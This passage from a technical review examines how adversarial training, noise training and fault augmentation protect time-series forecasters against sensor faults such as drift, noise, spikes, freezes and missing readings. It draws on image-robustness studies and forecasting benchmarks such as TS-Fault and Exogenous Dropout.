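The limit on perturbation size explains some of the disagreement. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) tested several limits on CIFAR-10. A limit of 1/255 of the pixel range raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 82.7%, whereas the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%. But accuracy on fog and contrast fell with every method the paper compared. Gains were much smaller on ImageNet-100, a more varied set of images, where accuracy rose from 47.5%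 to at most 48.4%.

*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) changed networks' frequency preference directly by adding a term to the training loss. When this term steered an adversarially trained network toward high frequencies, accuracy fell on noisy images and rose on foggy and low-contrast ones. This is good evidence that frequency preference contributes to the trade-off. The paper also suggests that PGD training may make networks depend too heavily on a few low-frequency features, which common corruptions can easily disrupt.

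Matching the frequencies of a fault is not enough to train against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on the most severe real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. In forecasting, adding slow random noise to prepare for a frozen sensor would be a similar mistake, because the noise has no flat run for the model to learn to recognize.

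Training on a variety of realistic corruptions worked better. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on all but one corruption at a time and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training on 12 of 13 corruptions. It rose from 82.3% to 90.2% on reduced contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog. This test resembles the use of transfer faults in SensorFault-Bench, but it was easier in some cases because the training set still contained corruptions similar to the missing one, such as other kinds of noise.

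### From images to forecasts

There is less evidence about frequencies in forecasting, and most of it compares architectures, not training methods. *RouteTS* (2026) presents a forecaster that picks out the main cycles in its input, and attributes the model's resistance to noise to filtering out high frequencies. As Gaussian noise on solar-power data rose to its highest level, the model's error grew from 0.186 to 0.324, while the error of PhaseFormer, a transformer, grew from 0.192 to 0.853. The test used only fast noise, so it cannot show whether the model also resists offsets.

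*Benchmarking M-LTSF* (Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn, 2025) tested four architectures on artificial series with known noise, including slow disturbances. Independent noise and Brownian noise, which accumulates from step to step and so drifts slowly, both consistently reduced accuracy when strong relative to the signal. The architectures had different weaknesses. For example, S-Mamba was sensitive to noise that followed the trend, and iTransformer to noise that followed the seasonal cycle.

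Janssen and colleagues also object to treating slow waves as signal and fast ones as noise, because useful patterns can occur at any frequency. For a wind turbine, for example, a sudden change in wind speed may be the best available sign of a change in power. Training that makes the forecaster ignore fast changes would then reduce its accuracy on clean data.

An image classifier can learn to ignore brightness because a brighter photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A forecaster usually needs the level of a series to predict its future level, so it cannot ignore an offset without losing that information. In the corrupted channel alone, a constant offset looks the same as a real change that began before the window, although another channel may reveal the fault.

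Offsets and attenuation both act slowly, so frequency doesn't distinguish them either. In the linear example, smaller weights reduced the error under an offset but increased it under attenuation. Protection therefore depends on the total weight as well as the frequencies to which the forecaster responds.

### Where the linear account may fail for deep forecasters

Bishop's derivative penalty applies to neural networks only when the noise is small. He also assumes a network flexible enough to come close to the best possible forecast. The strongest noise in SensorFault-Bench is large, and a network may respond to it very differently than its local derivatives imply.

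In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, penalizing the derivatives directly helped much less than training with noise or adversarial training. If small-noise theory explained the benefits of those two methods, the penalty should have helped about as much.

They also observed that a network trained only on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss when the test images contained almost that much noise, and did worse on cleaner images. The network had adapted to one noise level. This cannot happen in a linear forecaster, where independent noise can only increase the average squared error, by s² Σwᵢ². Adding noise to only half of the training images largely fixed the problem and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. This suggests training a forecaster on a mix of clean and noisy windows, or varying the noise level, instead of training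 at a single level.

Nonlinear forecasters can also treat unusual readings differently from normal ones. A linear forecaster responds ten times as strongly to a spike of 7.5 as to one of 0.75. A network could learn to limit its response to extreme values and still respond to ordinary changes, so it might resist spikes without averaging. But it may behave unpredictably on flat or stretched windows if its training data contained nothing similar.

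Some architectures determine how a forecaster responds to an offset, however it is trained. PatchTST, for example, rescales each window before forecasting and reverses the rescaling afterwards. If a whole channel is offset by 0.75, the model removes the offset when it subtracts the window's mean and adds it back at the end, so that channel's forecast shifts by exactly 0.75. Attenuation shrinks the forecast by the same factor as the readings. Changing the network's weights cannot alter either effect, so all three training methods leave PatchTST's response to these two faults unchanged, apart from any change in the clean forecast itself.

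The worst attack on a linear forecaster with positive weights is a uniform offset, but the attacks PGD finds against a deep network may look different. Adversarial training may therefore protect a deep forecaster from drift less well than the linear formula suggests.

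## Evidence from other fault tests, and faults that occur together

In SensorFault-Bench, adversarial and randomized training reduced degradation most on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where noise was often the worst fault. Fault augmentation reduced it most on the freeway data, where availability faults did the most harm. That benchmark injects one simulated fault at a time. Other recent benchmarks cover more complicated faults, but most compare architectures and train every model in the ordinary way. However, one experiment on electricity prices, reservoir levels and weather tested training on missing channels, which also protected against noise.

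### Faults that develop over time or spread between channels

*TS-Fault* tests 21 forecasters, from a rule that repeats the last reading to large pretrained models, on six datasets covering electricity transformers, electricity use and weather. Each forecaster predicts the next 96 readings per channel from the previous 336, once with a clean history and once with a faulty one. The benchmark compares both forecasts with the same clean future. None of the forecasters used a robustness method, so the results show which faults do harm but not which training methods protect against them.

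The last column gives the range of the 21 models' median increases in error.

| Fault | What happens to the input | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A spike, burst or short shift appears, and its timing is distorted | −1% to 18% |
| Dependency fracture | Related channels react to a common event with the wrong delay, strength or sign | 0% to 3% |
| Regime change with missing data | Trend, cycle and volatility change partway through, and blocks of readings vanish around the change | 9% to 87,200% |
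| Cascading failure | A faulty sensor's error spreads to dependent channels after a delay, and they then lose readings | 8% to 10,200% |

*TS-Fault* attributes this gap to the kind of fault, since the first two distort only observations and the last two alter the process that generates them. The size and position of the faults may explain much of it. The rule that repeats the last reading had a median error increase of 0% under the first two faults, so they usually left the newest reading unchanged. Across all four faults, the rule's mean squared error rose from 1.2 to 129.5. If the first two contributed almost nothing to that rise and the data are standardized, as the clean errors suggest, the last two typically moved the newest reading by about 16 standard deviations, and by nearly 5 at the mildest difficulty level. By comparison, the strongest drift in SensorFault-Bench is 0.75 standard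 deviations.

*Taming the Recent-Data Bias* reports that forecasters commonly rely heavily on the newest readings, a weakness that makes their forecasts vulnerable to any disturbance near the end of the window. A spike in the newest reading could therefore do much more harm than the time-warped shocks did.

The architectures differed enormously under these large faults.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Average error under faults |
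|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 |
| Last reading repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 |

*TS-Fault* suggests that recurrent networks dilute a fault by smoothing their hidden state. A GRU also keeps that state between −1 and 1, which limits how far an extreme reading can move the forecast. DLinear has no such limit, and PatchTST carries the input window's level directly into its forecast. Limiting the effect of extreme readings would help less against the smaller faults in SensorFault-Bench.

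### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

*TS-Fault* finds a rank correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness, and concludes that choosing the most accurate forecaster can be worse than choosing at random. But it ranks forecasters for robustness by their median percentage increase in error. A small clean error inflates that percentage, which puts accurate forecasters at a disadvantage. The median also misses severe failures, because half of the tests use the two nearly harmless faults. The rule that repeats the last reading ranks fourth for robustness, although its error grew about a hundredfold.

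When the same 21 models are ranked by their average error under faults, the ranking has a correlation of about 0.05 with clean accuracy. By this measure, choosing a model by its clean accuracy is about as good as choosing at random. N-BEATS ranks first on clean data and fourth under faults, while TimesFM falls from second to twentieth.

The correlations for individual faults fit this interpretation. They are 0.93 and 0.95 for the first two faults, which barely changed the errors, and 0.03 and 0.06 for the last two.

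### Faults missing from the training methods

None of the three training methods, as SensorFault-Bench applies them, fully reproduces these four faults. The transfer faults used for fault augmentation include neither spikes nor distorted timing, though both would be easy to add in code. Broken relationships between channels (dependency fractures) are harder to cover, because random noise disturbs each channel independently and PGD can push related channels in opposite directions only within its size limit. Omitting dependency fractures may not matter much, since they raised no model's median error by more than 3%.

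Linear drift resembles the new trend in the regime change, and packet loss resembles the gaps, but no transfer fault changes the length of a cycle or concentrates the gaps around a transition. Drift and trimming can imitate the first broken sensor in a cascade, but they do not spread its error to other channels. An operator who knew which measurements depend on which could simulate that spread by adding a scaled, delayed copy of the first sensor's error to the dependent channels.

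Training on simulated regime changes can teach a forecaster to ignore real ones. *TS-Fault* keeps the original future as the target, so it treats the new regime as false. When a power grid really enters emergency operation, the future follows the new regime, and the forecaster's predictions would be wrong.

*Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) simulates anomalies that alter only the input and anomalies that alter both the input and the target. An extra loss term links changes in the model's internal representation to changes in the correct forecast, so that the model learns when an anomaly should change its forecast. The paper reports better forecasts under anomalies, with no loss of accuracy on normal data, for road traffic, electricity use and a real record of cash demand.

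### Earlier results on drift, noise and irregular sampling

In their 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues trained nine architectures on six datasets and applied ten disturbances, usually to 10% of the sensors. For each disturbance, they divided the error on clean data by the error on disturbed data and averaged this ratio over severities. They then multiplied the ten averages to get a score, where 1 means no harm.

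| Architecture | Clean test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.259 | 0.28 |
| Transformer | 0.358 | 0.47 |
| GRU | 0.462 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | 0.502 | 0.64 |

If all ten disturbances had been equally harmful, these scores would mean that each one raised error by about 14% for DLinear and 5% for the LSTM. The scores vary widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for the LSTM. Still, recurrent networks were also the most stable in *TS-Fault*, which used very different faults.

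In the 2025 benchmark, missing data did more harm overall than drift or noise. That result is not directly comparable with SensorFault-Bench, because removing readings also changed which part of the series the model had to predict. Noise was often the worst fault on the Beijing and wind-turbine data in SensorFault-Bench, where it could affect up to half of the continuous channels instead of a tenth.

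Windmann and colleagues closely examined the example of DLinear on data from a water-treatment plant. Irregular sampling, whether too fast or too slow, did not harm the model, but spikes and sensors that flipped between two states did. Windmann and colleagues did not test any training defence, and proposed training on disturbances and adversarial augmentation as future work.

### Spikes, level shifts and a different attention mechanism

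Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting Under Realistic Corruptions*, changed the architecture instead of the training data. A transformer's attention mechanism combines parts of the history according to how similar they are. Their version learns a different measure of distance for each comparison, so it can adapt to the local shape of the series. They report that it significantly reduced degradation and consistently outperformed a transformer and a linear model. The comparison is between architectures, so it does not establish whether noise training or fault augmentation would have helped an ordinary transformer as much.

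The TSRBench test suite scales spikes and level shifts to the extremes of each series. According to the documentation dongbeank published with the software, the program estimates a threshold that the series would exceed with a chosen probability. This probability falls from 0.16% at the mildest of five levels to 0.01% at the most severe. In a normally distributed series, those thresholds lie about 2.9 and 3.7 standard deviations above the average. Level shifts also become more frequent with severity, and their duration increases from about 6 time steps to about 15.

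This calibration makes a fault unusual for its channel, whereas a fixed offset of 0.75 standard deviations may not be. The fault still won't necessarily resemble the instrument's real faults, because ordinary readings contain no information about how a sensor breaks.

### A paired test of training with missing channels

Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, studied forecasters that use covariates, which are additional series such as a forecast of electricity demand. They trained five architectures with and without a simple form of fault augmentation. At each training step, the augmentation sets each covariate to zero for the whole window with 30% probability and multiplies the rest by 1.43 to preserve the average input.

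They then tested three faults:

- **Noise:** Every covariate gains Gaussian noise as large as its ordinary variation.
- **Misalignment:** The covariates shift in time by a random number of steps, from 3 to 24.
- **Missing data:** Every covariate becomes zero.

The table gives results for five electricity markets, first without dropout and then with it. Each figure is the percentage by which the error exceeds that of a PatchTST model using only the target's own history. A negative figure means the covariates still help.

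| Architecture | Clean | Noise | Misalignment | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | −27.5 → −26.1 | 32.2 → 3.4 | 24.8 → −7.9 | 23.7 → −4.3 |
| TimeXer | −17.9 → −17.3 | 34.3 → 25.1 | 19.0 → 7.1 | 27.5 → 13.2 |
| iTransformer | 15.5 → 9.9 | 61.9 → 31.4 | 60.8 → 30.5 | 51.9 → 35.2 |
| CrossLinear | 15.5 → 16.8 | 62.3 → 32.3 | 48.5 → 24.2 | 50.7 → 29.1 |
| BoundEx | −16.5 → −11.9 | 28.9 → 11.3 | 1.3 → −1.4 | 28.3 → 3.6 |

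Dropout reduced the error under every fault. Noise raised DAG's error to about 1.8 times its clean level without dropout and about 1.4 times with it. With the reservoir and weather data included, dropout helped in 39 of 45 comparisons, or 29 of 33 when architectures that did not train stably are excluded. Most of the exceptions involved misalignment. The increase in clean error ranged from about 2% for DAG on the electricity data to 8% on the weather data.

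The missing-data test closely resembles the training, but the protection against noise is a genuine transfer to another kind of fault. A linear forecaster shows how this can happen. Let cₖ be the amount that covariate k contributes to the forecast, r the clean residual and p the dropout probability. The average training loss is

> r² + p/(1 − p) · Σ cₖ²

At p = 0.3, the penalty is 0.43 times the sum of squared contributions. Like the penalty in randomized training, it favours spreading weight over covariates that carry the same information, and this spreading also reduces the effect of independent noise.

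The forecaster can lower the penalty further by relying more on the target's own history, which Hu and Ai never corrupted. That reliance would help little when the target's sensor fails, as it can in SensorFault-Bench. Their results therefore support dropout for unreliable auxiliary data but do not show that it protects against a fault in the target's sensor.

Hu and Ai also compared the effects of training and architecture. They built BoundEx with a gate meant to limit the covariates' influence and a direct path back to a forecast made from the target's history. Without that path or dropout, noise on the electricity data raised its error to 81.2% above the reference. The path alone reduced this to 28.9%, dropout alone to 25.8% and both together to 11.3%. On the reservoir data, the path accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The gate did not close when the covariates were corrupted.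 On the electricity data, DAG with dropout had a lower average error than BoundEx with dropout in all four conditions.

### When faults overlap

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested adversarial training, randomized training or fault augmentation against overlapping sensor faults, or against attacks and faults together. Windmann and colleagues and *TS-Fault* both leave combined faults to future work. TSRBench has a combined setting, but it places shifts and spikes at different times within a series, so they never affect the same reading.

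Tests of single faults can miss serious interactions between faults. In the earlier example of an hourly series, forecaster A repeats the last reading and forecaster B averages the last four. The faults in the table are noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a freeze that holds the last three readings at the value before them.

| Condition | A: last reading | B: average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.200 | 0.334 |
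| Noise only | 1.200 | 0.584 |
| Freeze only | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Freeze, then noise | 1.688 | 0.938 |
| Noise, then freeze | 1.688 | 1.688 |

If the sensor freezes and the transmission line then adds noise, B still averages four independent errors. If a noisy sensor freezes, it repeats the same error four times, and averaging doesn't reduce it. Randomized training favours averaging, so its protection against noise could disappear here. Fault augmentation could include both orders, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight faults form 28 pairs, or 56 if the order matters.

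Attacks on faulty data pose a similar problem for adversarial training. PGD normally searches close to clean windows, but an attacker who alters readings from a sensor that is already drifting starts from a window that may be far outside that region.

*IdealTSF* (2025) combines related defences by pretraining on poor-quality data and adding adversarial disturbances later in training. The paper reports that this improves a basic attention model and recommends the method for noisy data. Testing whether the two defences work together against sensor failures would require training models with neither defence, with each alone and with both, then testing every model on faults, on attacks and on the two combined.

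### Faults recorded in the field

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have tested the three training methods on recorded sensor faults. Brandt and colleagues drove a real car, but they simulated the sensor failures. Windmann and colleagues call for field studies that compare how models rank under simulated and recorded faults.

A study of recorded faults would be harder to run than a simulation because a recorded fault has no clean copy. If a river gauge drifts during a flood, poor forecasts may result from the drift, the flood or both. A second gauge nearby could supply the clean history. Without one, researchers could compare treated and untreated models on the same faulty period. That would show which model forecasts better, but not how much of its error the fault caused. To score the forecasts, they would also need trustworthy future values, which a broken target sensor cannot provide.

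### Marking missing readings

Some forecasters receive a mask along with the readings. *CoIFNet* (2025) defines the mask as a table the same size as the input, with a 1 for each observed reading and a 0 for each missing one. The mask lets the model distinguish a real zero from a gap.

A mask is just as useful when the system fills gaps with the last valid reading, as SensorFault-Bench does. For example, if the true series is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and no new reading arrives after hour 2, the filled series is 10, 20, 20, 20, 20.

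| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, for a gap or a stuck sensor | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mask for a gap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask for a stuck sensor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the hourly process from the earlier example, the best weight on the last reading is 0.9 when the sensor works and 0.08 when an outage has left that reading 24 hours older than the target. If each situation occurs half the time, a forecaster with a single weight does best with a weight of 0.49, which gives an average error of 0.76. A mask lets it switch between the two weights, which lowers the average error to 0.59. Most of the remaining error comes from the outages, because the mask doesn't restore the lost information.

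The forecaster has to learn how to use the mask. *Merlin* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which researchers hide parts of a complete training set at different rates. This is fault augmentation in which the forecaster is also told where the gaps are. Many methods of this kind hide random individual points rather than the continuous blocks that a power cut removes.

Other systems estimate the missing values before forecasting. *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) cautions that poor estimates can also corrupt the observed data. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) uses a mask instead of estimating the missing values.

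A stuck sensor keeps sending numbers, so only a separate detector can correct its mask, for example by setting it to 0 after six identical readings. Until then, the forecaster would treat the repeated readings as real. The detector would also raise false alarms, such as when a rain gauge repeatedly reads zero in dry weather. Training should therefore include both mistakes, with some frozen readings marked as valid and some valid readings marked as missing.
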